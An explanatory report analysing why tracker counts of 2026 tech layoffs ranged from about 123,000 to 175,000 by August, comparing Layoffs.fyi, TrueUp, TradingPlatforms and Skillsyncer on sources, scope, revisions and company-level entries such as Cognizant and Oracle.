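# Why 2026 tech layoff counts ranged from 123,000 to 175,000 by August

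## Which 2026 tech layoff counts were published, and where did each come from?

No official agency keeps a running worldwide total of job cuts at technology companies, so news reports take their totals from private websites and firms that list individual cuts and add them up. On 1 September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Over 175,000 tech jobs cut in 2026* (2026) put the year's losses above 175,000. A day later, Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026) put them at 123,305.

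The published totals between 123,000 and 129,000 all appear to come from one website, Layoffs.fyi, quoted on different days. Its count moved within a band of about 5,000 between 2 August and 10 September. The totals from 163,000 upwards come from a British firm called TradingPlatforms, a job-search platform called TrueUp and, for the Hindustan Times figure, a source that remains unidentified. The choice of day therefore explains perhaps a tenth of the gap between 123,305 and 175,000, and the choice of source explains the rest.

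### The basic terms

A *layoff* ends a job for the employer's business reasons, such as saving money or closing a product line, and not because of anything the worker did. An *announced cut* is the number of jobs a company says it will eliminate, whether or not anyone has left yet. In early September, for example, Uber said it planned to cut about 3,300 corporate jobs, according to Business Standard's *From Oracle to Amazon* (2026).

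A *tracker* is a private website or firm that lists layoffs and adds them up. Each entry, called a *layoff event*, gives a company, a date and, where known, the number of people laid off. One company can have many events; Layoffs.fyi lists five for Amazon in 2026, according to Business Standard, and most of Amazon's 17,267 cuts come from a single announcement of 16,000 in January. A count of companies, such as "299 companies", is therefore different from a count of events, such as "524 layoffs", though news reports use both to convey how widespread the cuts are.

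A *year-to-date count* is the total recorded from 1 January to a stated day. A *snapshot* is a tracker's year-to-date count as it stood on the day someone quoted it. Trackers change old entries, so a later snapshot can be lower than an earlier one.

US law requires employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, called a *WARN notice*, as Boing Boing's *Site tracks significant U.S. layoffs* (2026) explains. State labor departments publish these notices, and some trackers use them as data.

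### The low figures

Roger Lee, a startup founder, has run Layoffs.fyi since 2020. The front page of its *Tech and Startup Layoff Tracker* shows running counts for each year of employees laid off and companies that laid them off. Anyone may reuse the data for free with attribution, and the site has a separate page of resources for journalists. Both probably help explain why the site appears in so many news reports.

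Notebookcheck's *Tech layoffs in 2026 have already surpassed last year's total* (2026), published on 2 August, reports more than 124,000 tech job cuts in the first seven months of the year, citing Layoffs.fyi. Dexter's *ИИ забирает работу?* (2026), published in Russian on the technology site iXBT the same day, gives the same figure. It also credits Layoffs.fyi but lists the Notebookcheck article as its source. The Notebookcheck article is marked as updated on 5 October, but Dexter's article shows that the figure was already in use on 2 August.

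Two more figures appear in *截至今年8月，科技行业裁员12.6万人已超去年全年* (2026), an item from the technology site IT之家 that the Chinese portal 凤凰网 (ifeng) carried on 15 August. The item summarises a report published the day before by the US site Futurism. It gives 125,759 layoffs as of 6 August, credited to the business magazine Fast Company, and 126,305 about a week later, credited to Layoffs.fyi.

Fast Company's figure of 125,759 and 凤凰网's figure of 126,305 most likely come from the same tracker, Layoffs.fyi, about a week apart. If so, their closeness provides no independent support for either number. The 凤凰网 item describes the Layoffs.fyi count as having climbed to 126,305 within a week, which treats Fast Company's number as an earlier reading of the same count. Fast Company's *Tech layoffs August update* (2026) covered the first week of August, when Zillow, TikTok and Etsy were all cutting staff. Open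 Magazine's *Why is Etsy Cutting 220 Jobs Despite Rising Sales?* (2026) gives matching round numbers of more than 125,000 employees at over 260 companies.

In September, two Indian newspapers quoted Layoffs.fyi directly. Free Press Journal reported 123,305 employees at 289 companies on 2 September, and Business Standard reported 128,536 at 299 companies by 10 September. The Free Press Journal figure is exactly 3,000 lower than the mid-August snapshot. New layoffs cannot lower a running total, so someone must have revised the list or misquoted its total.

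In this count's 10 September snapshot, four of the 299 companies account for 59,667 cuts, or 46 per cent of the total: Oracle (21,000), Amazon (17,267), Dell (11,000) and Meta (10,400).

### The high figures

TradingPlatforms connects customers with brokers and also publishes analyses of tech layoffs. Its analysts work largely from other people's lists. For an analysis dated 26 June, they reviewed several databases of WARN notices, the news site TechCrunch, TrueUp and Layoffs.fyi, according to HR Dive (2026).

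The firm's total rose through the summer. It stood at 153,965 on 2 July, according to Dayanand's *Tech layoffs near 154,000 in 2026 amid AI restructuring* (2026). Compare the Cloud's *AI Drove More Than Half of 2026's Tech Layoffs* (2026) reported it as 160,377. On 8 August the Indian news agency IANS reported 163,427 layoffs that companies "have announced", in *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026) (a lakh is 100,000). That figure is at least consistent with the accompanying breakdown. TradingPlatforms put enterprise software at 13,308 cuts, or 8.14 per cent of the total, which implies a total of roughly 163,500.

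TradingPlatforms consults the other two trackers, so its total is not an independent check on either. One sign of this is that Dayanand compares the July figure with 246,000 layoffs for 2025, which is TrueUp's rounded total for that year and about double the Layoffs.fyi total.

TrueUp, a job-search platform, keeps its own layoff list. CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026) put TrueUp's total at over 135,700 by mid-May, including people "either laid off or part of announced cuts". IBTimes UK's *Tech Layoffs Surge to 59,000 in 2026* (2026) had earlier cited a TrueUp count of 59,121 workers in 171 events, an average of 704 workers a day. At that average, the total covers 84 days, which dates the count to about 25 March.

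The August number comes from *Startup Layoffs News* (Bonenkamp, 2026), an entrepreneur's blog post that quotes TrueUp's count of 175,196 people in 524 layoffs. The post doesn't give an exact day, but the newest cuts it lists are from early August. A founder's blog is a less reliable source than a news agency, but the number is precise, the post names the tracker, and the total is consistent with the trend in the spring snapshots.

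The table sets out the August and September figures in order of date.

| Date | Count | Tracker | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August (reported) | Over 124,000 | Layoffs.fyi | Notebookcheck, relayed on iXBT by Dexter |
| Early August | 175,196 in 524 events | TrueUp | Bonenkamp |
| 6 August | 125,759 | Most likely Layoffs.fyi | Fast Company, relayed by 凤凰网 |
| 8 August (reported) | 163,427 | TradingPlatforms | IANS |
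| About 13 August | 126,305 | Layoffs.fyi | Futurism, relayed by 凤凰网 |
| 1 September (reported) | Over 175,000 | Not established; TrueUp is the closest match | Hindustan Times |
| 2 September (reported) | 123,305 at 289 companies | Layoffs.fyi | Free Press Journal |
| 10 September | 128,536 at 299 companies | Layoffs.fyi | Business Standard |

The counts from the first half of August are the easiest to compare because their dates fall within two weeks of one another. Layoffs.fyi had 126,305, TradingPlatforms had 163,427 and TrueUp had 175,196. The highest and lowest differ by 48,891 people, more than nine times as much as the Layoffs.fyi count changed over the following four weeks.

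### Who counted the 175,000?

The headline and summary of the Hindustan Times report give the number without naming a tracker. It can't have come from Layoffs.fyi, which showed 123,305 a day later. TrueUp and TradingPlatforms are the obvious candidates, but it could have come from another compiler.

TrueUp's early August count of 175,196 best matches the newspaper's "over 175,000", but the date is harder to explain. TrueUp's count had grown by about 39,500 since mid-May, or some 480 people a day. At that rate it would have reached about 188,000 by 1 September, and a newspaper consulting it that day would be unlikely to write "over 175,000". So if the number is TrueUp's, either the count barely moved in August or the newspaper used a figure that was already several weeks old. Both are plausible, since Layoffs.fyi's total was lower at the start of September than in the middle of August, and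 news reports often reuse each other's numbers.

TradingPlatforms' count fits the 175,000 figure less well. It rose by 9,462 between 2 July and 8 August, about 256 a day, and at that pace would have reached roughly 169,600 by 1 September. To pass 175,000 by then, it would have had to grow almost twice as fast, which is possible if companies announced a few large layoffs that month or TradingPlatforms added a batch of older cuts.

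TrueUp is the more likely source of the Hindustan Times' figure, but the link is unproven. TrueUp's total for 31 August or 1 September would largely settle the question. Until then, it is safer to attribute "over 175,000" to the newspaper and 175,196 to TrueUp. The top of the range is the same either way, because TrueUp's count had reached that level in August.

On 24 September, Madhyamam (2026), a Malayalam-language news outlet in southern India, reported 176,000 jobs lost worldwide in the first nine months of the year. Its headline says that other sectors were cutting jobs alongside tech, and its summary says that the losses went beyond tech. If so, this count is broader than any in the table and does not confirm the similar Hindustan Times figure. Placing it after that figure would suggest that tech layoffs had risen by only about 1,000 in three weeks, when Uber alone had announced more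 than three times that many.

*Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026), published on the technology site TechRepublic on 23 October, put the number of workers affected at 196,000, above the August high of 175,000. Its headline and summary don't name a tracker, so we can't use the figure to work out how far any one count had risen since August.

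## How do the trackers find layoffs and correct their totals?

Trackers rely on published information about layoffs. Companies announce layoffs in press releases or memos to staff, and reporters hear about some from employees. Larger US employers send WARN notices to their state. Companies whose shares trade in the US also report major events, which can include large layoffs, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, on a form called an 8-K. *Tracking Real Time Layoffs with SEC Filings* (Crane, Green and colleagues, 2024) linked companies' 8-K filings to their WARN notices and found that the filings sometimes came out before the notices.

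One layoff can therefore appear in several sources, with a different number in each. If a company announces 1,000 job cuts worldwide and files a WARN notice for 300 of them in California, a tracker that reads both documents has to match them up, or its total will be 300 too high.

### Layoffs.fyi

Roger Lee started Layoffs.fyi as a pandemic project to draw attention to the layoffs of 2020 and help people who had lost their jobs find companies that were hiring, according to the site's press page. The front page now also links to Comprehensive.io, which offers salary ranges for 6,000 tech companies.

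Lee lists a layoff if the media has reported it, the company has announced it or he has verified it in some other way. Readers can send in layoffs he has missed. He leaves out rumours and unverified reports because "accuracy takes priority over completeness", and he expects his totals to be too low as a result. Since March 2020 the list has grown to more than 4,400 events at more than 2,900 companies.

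Each entry links to its source. Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker*, a separate page for cuts that a company or the press has attributed to AI, lists the company, number of employees, percentage, date and source. The main list is a public table on the front page, and journalists can ask Lee for a full export. The totals update automatically, so when Lee edits an old entry, the new total replaces the previous one on the page. The previous total can then be found mainly in articles that quoted it.

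### TrueUp

TrueUp's list belongs to a job-search business. TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026) says that TrueUp collects reports of layoffs at tech companies and estimates a total for each month. This may mean that TrueUp works out the size of a cut when nobody has published one, or just that it adds up the rough numbers in the press. TechSpot doesn't mention any rule for deciding which reports to count, like Lee's rule against rumours.

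According to a blog post by the software vendor Actually Useful Extensions, an entry lists a company, a size, a date and a sector. A vendor's blog is a weak source, but the TrueUp figures that journalists quote are consistent with it. In March, for example, IBTimes UK reported the number of layoff events, the number of workers affected and a daily average. TrueUp also publishes a chart that shows individual companies as blocks within each month, so outsiders can see at least some of what makes up the total.

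### TradingPlatforms

Tracking layoffs is a sideline for TradingPlatforms, a broker-matching firm that IBS Intelligence, a fintech publication, calls a financial research platform. It relies on layoff announcements, WARN filings and "independent reports", according to African Eye Report's *Tech Sector Layoffs Nearing 100K in the first 4 Months* (2026). The last category is vague, but it presumably includes the lists of TrueUp and Layoffs.fyi. A tracker that copies from other trackers also copies their mistakes, and it doesn't automatically pick up their corrections. If Lee lowers an entry in August, a copy TradingPlatforms made in June stays the same until an analyst rechecks it.

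The firm publishes its method and dataset on its website, according to Compare the Cloud. The raw data is also on Google Drive for anyone to reuse with attribution, according to African Eye Report. The entries are detailed enough to break down by company, country and sector. The UK figure of 247, for instance, consists of 100 cuts at Nothing, 90 at Snyk and 57 at Travelport.

A few large entries can change this total substantially in a short time. IBS Intelligence reported it as 132,393. That figure seems to come from the firm's analysis of 26 June, because the counts HR Dive lists from the analysis for four countries add up to 131,426. By 2 July the total was 153,965, about 21,600 higher. Compare the Cloud's *Tech Sector Hits 154,000 Layoffs in H1 2026* (2026) lists 15,000 cuts at the IT services company Cognizant and about 5,500 at Microsoft. If both entries were new, they would account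 for about 20,500 of the increase. Microsoft's probably was new, since the article calls the company the most recent to act, but Cognizant's is less certain.

### Skillsyncer

Skillsyncer gets its layoff data from company announcements, SEC filings, LinkedIn and news outlets such as Bloomberg, Reuters and TechCrunch, according to *Tech Sector Has Cut 100,000 Jobs in 2026; Bigger Wave Still Coming* (2026), published on the data graphics site Voronoi. The site doesn't name the people who run Skillsyncer. Voronoi's chart puts Skillsyncer's count at 100,443 people in 155 layoffs at 143 companies and breaks it down by month and company, so each entry must contain at least a company, a number and a date.

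Voronoi presents the count as covering the first four months of 2026, but the count probably stopped early in April. Voronoi gives 28,683 cuts in January, 20,138 in February and 49,802 in March, which leaves only 1,820 for April.

### What happens when a company gives no number?

On 15 September, *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring, but hiring continues* (Hale, 2026) reported a layoff whose size no tracker could determine from the company's statements. Other companies give a percentage of staff, which trackers can convert to a number of layoffs only if they know the total number of staff.

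Skillsyncer counts only layoffs with a reported headcount, according to Voronoi, so a company that announces a 10 per cent cut without giving a number of jobs adds nothing to the total.

Lee's list seems to work in much the same way. It has separate columns for the number of employees and the percentage, so an entry can give a percentage and leave the number blank. Keenable's *Layoffs.fyi now counts 115,430 tech workers cut across 152 companies*, an automatically generated report, extracted 143 events from the list and classed 46 of them, about a third, as percentage-only. That share is a rough guide because the software may have missed some numbers.

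A change in Layoffs.fyi's total for 2025 also suggests that many entries have no headcount. In spring 2026, *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (Helhoski and VanderKnyff, 2026) gave that total as 122,549 people at 257 companies. By mid-August it was 122,606 people at 278 companies, according to 凤凰网, an increase of 21 companies but only 57 people. Most of the added companies were probably listed without a headcount, though Lee may also have lowered some older entries.

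But a reporter can convert a percentage into a headcount. In May, sources told the Wall Street Journal that PayPal wanted to eliminate about 20 per cent of its workforce over two to three years. TechSpot noted that this could mean 4,760 people and that it was unclear how many, if any, would go in May. TrueUp's chart nevertheless had a large block for PayPal, and Free Press Journal names PayPal among the companies with roughly 4,000 cuts or more in Layoffs.fyi's data. So both trackers appear to have a headcount for a plan that reached the press as a percentage. According to IBS Intelligence, TradingPlatforms also includes the plan in its report on financial technology, as 20 per cent of nearly 24,000 employees.

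TradingPlatforms' number for Microsoft, which is higher than the 4,800 on Layoffs.fyi, may be another estimate. Compare the Cloud gives it as approximately 5,500, or around 2.5 per cent of 220,000 employees, and adds that Microsoft has not confirmed an exact figure. Since 2.5 per cent of 220,000 is exactly 5,500, TradingPlatforms could have calculated the number from the percentage, or someone could have done the reverse.

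Cognizant matters more because its entry is so large. Compare the Cloud connects the 15,000 cuts with a cost programme of $230–320 million, but doesn't say whether that figure came from Cognizant. An entry of that size would rank third on Layoffs.fyi, between Amazon and Dell, but Free Press Journal's ranking of the list has no company between them. Lee may list Cognizant with a lower number or no number, or may not list it. Cognizant could account for up to 15,000 of the 37,122-person difference between the TradingPlatforms and Layoffs.fyi totals in the first half of August.

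In a hypothetical example, three companies announce layoffs in the same week. Tracker A records only published numbers, while Tracker B also estimates the missing ones. Tracker B bases its estimate for the second company on that company's headcount of 8,000, and its rough estimate of 200 for the third on posts by people who have lost their jobs.

| Company's announcement | Tracker A | Tracker B |
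|---|---|---|
| "We are cutting 1,000 jobs" | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| "We are cutting 10 per cent of staff" | Blank | 800 |
| "We are restructuring" | Blank | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Both trackers have found the same three layoffs, yet one total is twice the other. If the second company then reveals that it cut 500 jobs, Tracker A fills in its blank and its total rises to 1,500, while Tracker B replaces its estimate and its total falls to 1,700. A reader who sees only the totals moving in opposite directions might think that one of the trackers had made a mistake.

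Missing layoff numbers could explain a large part of the difference between the real counts. Without Oracle, Amazon, Dell and Meta, Layoffs.fyi counted 63,638 people at 285 companies as of 2 September. Keenable's extraction very roughly suggests that a third of those companies had no number. If so, and if their layoffs were as large on average as the others, filling in the missing numbers would add half as much again, or about 31,800 people. That is around two thirds of the 48,891-person gap between Layoffs.fyi and TrueUp in August.

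This is closer to an upper limit than a best guess. Companies that don't disclose a number are probably making smaller cuts on average, because a large layoff attracts reporters who will find one. There is also no proof that TrueUp supplies a number for every layoff where the company gave none.

Leaving blanks out doesn't guarantee a low total, either. Skillsyncer had reached 100,443, probably by early April. On 23 April, Helhoski and VanderKnyff, quoting Layoffs.fyi, put the year's layoffs at just over 92,000. Skillsyncer counted 30,254 layoffs at Oracle, while Layoffs.fyi showed 21,000 in September. That difference is larger than the gap between the two totals.

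### Why did the Layoffs.fyi count fall in August?

Layoffs.fyi's count for 2026 fell from 126,305 in mid-August to 123,305 by 2 September, then rose to 128,536 by 10 September. Either Lee revised the list or someone misquoted its total. A typo is possible because 126,305 and 123,305 differ by only one digit.

The fall of exactly 3,000 looks like a typing error. Layoffs.fyi listed just over 260 companies in early August and 289 on 2 September, so Lee was adding new layoffs during that time. For a revision to explain the fall, his reductions would have had to exceed his additions by exactly 3,000. That could happen if he removed a single entry of 3,000 and none of the new entries gave a number of layoffs, but otherwise it would be a coincidence.

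A typing error would also require a coincidence. If the true September count was 126,305, it exactly matched the mid-August count, even though the tracker had added companies. A journalist might have reused the August total, but would then have had to mistype it and probably pair it with a more recent company count.

The count would still have fallen even if the August figure were wrong. Notebookcheck had already reported more than 124,000 on 2 August, and Fast Company reported 125,759 on 6 August, both above 123,305.

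Andhrajyothy's *8 నెలల్లోనే.. 1.23 లక్షల మంది ఔట్‌* (2026), published in Telugu on 3 September, also gives the lower figure of 123,305 people at 289 companies, and says it covers layoffs to the end of August. It names almost the same companies as Free Press Journal in almost the same order, so the two articles may well have a common source, and the second adds little support for the figure.

Uber's layoffs provide a better test. On 2 September, the company announced that it would lay off about 3,300 people, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Uber to lay off 10% of staff in biggest cuts since COVID* (2026). Free Press Journal last updated its article at 1:10 p.m. Indian time that day, more than eight hours before BNN Bloomberg published the news, so its count almost certainly did not include Uber. The count of 10 September very probably did, because the company itself had announced the layoffs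 eight days earlier.

If the count on 2 September was 123,305, it rose by 5,231 over those eight days. Uber accounts for 3,300 of that, and the remaining 1,931 is plausible for a list that gained ten companies. If the count was 126,305, it rose by only 2,231. Uber's layoffs alone exceed that by 1,069, so Lee would have had to lower other entries by at least that much in early September.

A typing error would therefore still require a downward revision, but a smaller one, made in September, unless Lee's list still omitted Uber or gave it a much lower number more than a week after the announcement. The simpler explanation is that 123,305 was correct and that Lee revised the list in the second half of August.

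In that case he probably removed more than 3,000, because the new layoffs he added in those weeks would have offset part of the reduction. He might have deleted a duplicate, replaced an early press estimate with a lower confirmed number or decided that a company didn't belong on the list. He probably didn't move a layoff from 2026 to 2025, because the 2025 total was 122,606 people at 278 companies both in mid-August and on 2 September.

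The changed entry is harder to identify. The software company Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, so deleting its entry would match the fall exactly, but Free Press Journal still named Intuit among the listed companies in September. Oracle is another possibility. Free Press Journal mentions reports of about 3,000 layoffs at Oracle in India, and Andhrajyothy describes a further Oracle cut of 3,000 to 4,000 people as undecided. Lee could have deleted such an entry under his rule against unverified reports. But the reports were new in early September, and deleting the entry could explain the fall only if it was on the list by mid-August.

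A revision to Oracle's main entry is more plausible, since it is the largest on the list and other trackers have reported thousands more layoffs there. The entry showed about 21,000 on both September 2 and September 10. Comparing a full export from mid-August with one from early September would show which entries Lee changed.

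## Which companies and workers does each tracker treat as tech?

"Tech layoffs" can mean layoffs at tech companies, layoffs of people in tech jobs, or layoffs in one country's tech industry. A tracker's *scope* is its rule, stated or implied, for which companies, workers and countries it includes. Layoffs.fyi, TrueUp and TradingPlatforms all set their scope by employer. Once they include a company, they count the recruiters and salespeople it lays off as well as the programmers, including staff in other countries.

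The trackers therefore differ in scope mainly in which companies they list, but this explains less of the gap between their totals than one might expect. The largest single difference between TradingPlatforms and Layoffs.fyi comes from a press estimate for Cognizant.

### Which employers count?

The Layoffs.fyi front page offers a record of "all tech and startup layoffs since 2020", and the site's press page refers to "tech companies worldwide". Neither page defines "tech company".

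Roger Lee appears to define tech broadly. According to Free Press Journal, his list includes Lucid, which builds electric cars, Ericsson, which makes equipment for phone networks, and ASML, which makes the machines that produce computer chips. It also includes 250 layoffs at Zomato, an Indian food-delivery app. The word "startup" may explain some of these entries, since many startups use an app to sell something ordinary.

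TradingPlatforms defines tech about as broadly. Oman Observer's *Global tech workforce shrinks by over 156,000 jobs* (2026) lists some of the job cuts that TradingPlatforms links to AI, including 650 at the Australian phone company Telstra, 400 at the travel site lastminute.com and 140 at Gambling.com, which refers customers to online casinos and bookmakers.

Less is known about how TrueUp decides which companies count as tech. CFO Brew describes TrueUp's total as covering "tech companies" but doesn't define the term. AlgeriaTech (2026) notes that TrueUp and Layoffs.fyi count somewhat different populations, but gives no example of a company that appears on only one list.

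The table shows how seven hard cases fare.

| Employer | Why it is a hard case | What is known of its listing |
|---|---|---|
| Cognizant | Builds and runs computer systems for other companies | 15,000 at TradingPlatforms; no more than 4,760 on Layoffs.fyi |
| Uber | Sells rides through an app | 900 at TradingPlatforms by July; Layoffs.fyi very probably includes the 3,300 corporate posts cut in September |
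| Amazon | Combines a shop, warehouses and a cloud-computing business | About 17,000 on both lists |
| Lucid | Builds cars | On Layoffs.fyi |
| Ericsson | Makes telecom equipment | On Layoffs.fyi |
| Zomato | Delivers food | 250 on Layoffs.fyi |
| Walmart | Runs supermarkets but employs large technology teams | No listing confirmed |

Walmart is the hardest of these to classify for a tracker that sorts layoffs by employer. In May the company told staff that it would cut or relocate roughly 1,000 corporate jobs as it consolidated its technology and product teams, according to eWeek's *2026 Layoffs Tracker* (2026). Many of the affected workers presumably do the same work as staff at Amazon or Microsoft, but their employer is a supermarket chain. Anyone compiling a tracker that includes Walmart would also have to decide how many of the 1,000 jobs to count, because some workers may keep theirs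 by moving.

Free Press Journal names fewer than 20 of the 289 companies on Layoffs.fyi. Walmart isn't one of them, but it could still be on the tracker. CFO Brew mentions a similar case, the carmaker GM, which cut hundreds of IT roles in May.

### Which workers count?

The press page of Layoffs.fyi describes its totals as "Employees laid off and companies with layoffs in the tech sector". This is clearer than the front page's label for the same figures, "tech employees laid off", which sounds like a count of engineers.

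The entries fit the second description. Oracle's 21,000 layoffs were about 13 per cent of its whole workforce, according to Business Standard, and Amazon's total includes all 16,000 jobs it cut in January. Lee would need a breakdown by occupation to count only technical staff, and companies seldom publish one.

Gonzales warns against reading TrueUp's total, which had reached 196,349 by 23 October, as a count of technical positions alone.

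Many of the jobs in these totals are plainly not technical:

- Microsoft's July cuts covered sales and consulting as well as its Xbox games business, according to Compare the Cloud.
- TikTok cut 250 jobs when it closed an office in Nashville that moderated content, as AlgeriaTech reports.
- Uber's 560 layoffs in July mostly affected customer operations teams, according to Oman Observer.

Layoff counts include Uber's employees but not its drivers. The 3,300 corporate posts Uber cut in September were roughly 10 per cent of its workforce, according to Business Standard, which implies about 33,000 employees. That number can't include Uber's millions of drivers, most of whom work as independent contractors.

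Most of Amazon's cuts were also office jobs, but TradingPlatforms seems to have counted some warehouse workers. In the spring, TradingPlatforms added about 600 people to Amazon's 16,000. Oman Observer's *Tech layoffs at 93,000 in 4 months of 2026* (2026) says these workers included robotics and logistics staff and mentions the temporary closure of a Florida warehouse. Dayanand reports a WARN notice for around 600 jobs at an Amazon logistics site in Homestead, Florida. If these are the same jobs, TradingPlatforms' tech total includes some people who packed or moved parcels.

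A count by occupation would cover a different group of people. Suppose a software company lays off 40 engineers and 60 salespeople and recruiters, while a supermarket chain lays off 50 engineers. A count by employer gives 100 tech layoffs and a count by occupation gives 90. The totals are close, but only the software company's 40 engineers are in both.

### Which countries count?

Layoffs.fyi and TradingPlatforms cover companies worldwide and count their layoffs in every country. TrueUp seems to do the same, at least for American companies. CFO Brew reports that TrueUp's March total included 30,000 jobs at Oracle, and Oracle's cuts that month reached India, Canada and Mexico, according to IANS. So none of the three totals can be compared with a US-only count.

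TradingPlatforms also breaks its total down by country, using the location of each employer's headquarters, according to IT Edge News' *The summer calm before the storm* (2026). For enterprise software, meaning software for large organisations, IT Edge News' *Enterprise tech layoffs hit 13,000 in 2026 as ServiceNow cuts deep* (2026) puts TradingPlatforms' count at 13,308 layoffs, of which 11,792 were at US companies, 660 at Israeli ones and 456 at European ones. The remaining 400 roughly match the number of jobs the Canadian company OpenText cut worldwide. OpenText said the effect on its Canadian staff was minimal, so most of these "Canadian" layoffs happened in other countries.

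The American share also reflects where companies are based rather than where they cut jobs. On 12 August, TradingPlatforms attributed 133,853 of 164,864 layoffs, or 81.2 per cent, to companies with US headquarters. That figure probably includes 15,000 cuts at Cognizant, which is based in New Jersey, although Dayanand reports that the largest share of them is likely to be in India.

Some of the firm's country figures also contradict its company figures. In July it attributed 51,076 AI-linked cuts to the United States, according to Compare the Cloud. The same article gives AI-linked cuts of 25,754 at Oracle, 17,094 at Amazon, 15,000 at Cognizant and 10,400 at Meta. These four American companies add up to 68,248, well above the figure for the whole country. Even if TradingPlatforms had assigned Cognizant to India, the other three would still add up to more than the U.S. figure.

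### Where did Cognizant's 15,000 come from?

Cognizant announced a restructuring programme called Project Leap and said it expected to spend $230–320 million on severance, but it didn't say how many jobs it would cut. Gujarat Samachar's *Cognizant may lay off 12,000 to 15,000 jobs globally* (2026) explains how the press used the severance figure to estimate up to 15,000 layoffs.

The calculation was based on an assumed average salary in India of 1.5 million rupees and six months' severance, or 750,000 rupees (roughly $8,000) per person. For the United States, the assumptions were a $100,000 salary and four to six months' severance, or nearly $50,000 per person. Dividing the budget between the countries then gave a total of 12,000 to 15,000 layoffs.

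The number of layoffs depends heavily on how the budget is split between India and the United States. On these assumptions, Cognizant could pay for roughly 29,000 to 40,000 layoffs if it spent the whole budget in India, but only 4,600 to 6,400 if it spent it all in the United States.

Another estimate is much lower, at about 4,000 jobs, or roughly 1 per cent of Cognizant's staff. Free Press Journal's *Cognizant To Cut 4,000 Jobs, Launches 'Project Leap' Amid AI Shift* (2026) attributes this figure to the Indian business newspaper Mint, and Outlook Business' *Cognizant Plans 4,000 Job Cuts as AI Slows IT Demand* gives the same number. The higher range appears in Outlook Business' *Cognizant Plans to Cut Up to 15,000 Jobs*, which credits the financial news site Moneycontrol and says Cognizant was considering the cuts.

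TradingPlatforms used 15,000, the top of the higher range. Its press material refers to a "full list of tech companies with confirmed layoffs", but this figure was an outside estimate of planned layoffs. Using 4,000 instead would have lowered the firm's August total from 163,427 to 152,427.

On 10 September, Layoffs.fyi listed at most 4,760 layoffs at Cognizant, if it listed any, because PayPal ranked sixth with 4,760 and Cognizant wasn't in the top five. Lee could in theory have listed 15,000 in early August and deleted the entry later, but he would also have had to add around 12,000 new layoffs, because his total fell by only about 3,000 in the second half of August.

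The list may not have had a number for Cognizant. Free Press Journal's article on the September count seems to name companies roughly in order of layoff size, from Oracle down to Atlassian and Ericsson. An entry of 4,000 would have put Cognizant next to Block and Cisco, but the article doesn't mention it. Leaving Cognizant's number blank would fit Lee's rule against unverified reports.

### How do TradingPlatforms and Layoffs.fyi compare, company by company?

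AlgeriaTech credits the 6 August count of 125,759 to Layoffs.fyi, which confirms that Fast Company's figure came from that tracker. Two days later, IANS reported TradingPlatforms' total as 163,427, which is 37,668 higher.

| Company | TradingPlatforms | Layoffs.fyi | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognizant | 15,000 | Assumed to be 0 | 15,000 |
| Oracle | 25,254 | 21,000 | 4,254 |
| Microsoft | 5,500 | 4,800 | 700 |
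| Amazon | 17,094 | 17,267 | −173 |
| Total for the four | 62,848 | 43,067 | 19,781 |

These four companies account for about 19,800 of the gap, or roughly half, and Cognizant alone accounts for 40 per cent of it. If Layoffs.fyi did have a number for Cognizant, it was at most 4,760, and at that figure the four would explain about 15,000. Meta doesn't add to the gap because both lists have it at 10,400.

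The result is approximate because the Layoffs.fyi figures are from September, while TradingPlatforms' figures for Amazon and Microsoft are from July.

Oracle's figure is the least certain because the trackers combine its rounds of cuts in different ways. TradingPlatforms listed 25,754 for Oracle in July and again on 12 August. The 25,254 that IANS reported between those dates may therefore be out of date, and Oman Observer had already published that number in the spring. Using 25,754 would add 500 to the explained part of the gap. But if Lee's late-August revision took 3,000 off Oracle's entry, the two lists differed by only 1,254 on Oracle in early August.

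Dell adds to the difference between the trackers that needs explaining. Layoffs.fyi lists 11,000 layoffs at Dell, which Business Standard dates to March. In early July, however, TradingPlatforms' four largest entries were Oracle, Amazon, Cognizant and Meta, according to Compare the Cloud. Meta was fourth with 10,400, so TradingPlatforms must have listed fewer layoffs at Dell, or none.

The firm is unlikely to have added Dell's 11,000 before 8 August, since its total rose by only 9,462 between 2 July and that date. Dell makes computers, so any sensible definition of tech would include it. A difference in dating or an oversight is a more likely explanation than a narrower definition.

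Without Dell, the four companies leave 17,887 of the gap unexplained. If TradingPlatforms omitted Dell, its other entries must also make up for Dell's 11,000, and the unexplained part rises to 28,887.

### What makes up the rest of the gap?

IANS gives TradingPlatforms' figures for the five largest subsectors. Assuming that TradingPlatforms puts each company in a single subsector, the sizes of the biggest entries show where most of them must belong.

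Oracle's 25,254 layoffs fit only in cloud and SaaS (software as a service, which customers rent over the internet). Amazon's 17,094 are too many for the rest of that category or for IT services, so they must be in e-commerce. That leaves IT services as the only category with room for Cognizant's 15,000. Social media is the obvious category for Meta, though its layoffs could fit elsewhere.

| Subsector | Layoffs | Largest known entry | Left for other companies |
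|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and SaaS | 37,492 | Oracle, 25,254 | 12,238 |
| E-commerce and marketplaces | 22,633 | Amazon, 17,094 | 5,539 |
| IT services | 16,756 | Cognizant, 15,000 | 1,756 |
| Social media | 13,592 | Meta, 10,400 | 3,192 |
| Enterprise software | 13,308 | Cisco, 4,000 | 9,308 |
| All other subsectors | 59,646 | Not given | 59,646 |

TradingPlatforms, which has the higher total, counts IT services companies. Even if Lee excluded all of them from Layoffs.fyi, nearly all of the resulting difference would come from Cognizant's disputed number. The other IT services companies add up to only 1,756 layoffs.

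E-commerce and social media can explain few of the missing layoffs either. Excluding Amazon and Meta, the two sectors total 8,731 layoffs, and Layoffs.fyi also covers such companies, including Etsy.

The other subsectors are therefore the best place to look. They contain 59,646 layoffs, more than a third of the total. Each must have fewer than the 13,308 in enterprise software, which ranks fifth, so there must be at least five of them. They probably include hardware, financial technology, telecoms and transport.

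The borderline companies that reporters have named could explain only a small part of the gap. Telstra, lastminute.com, Gambling.com and the travel technology company Travelport, which cut 57 jobs, made 1,247 layoffs in total. If Layoffs.fyi omitted all four, that would explain 7 per cent of the missing 17,887.

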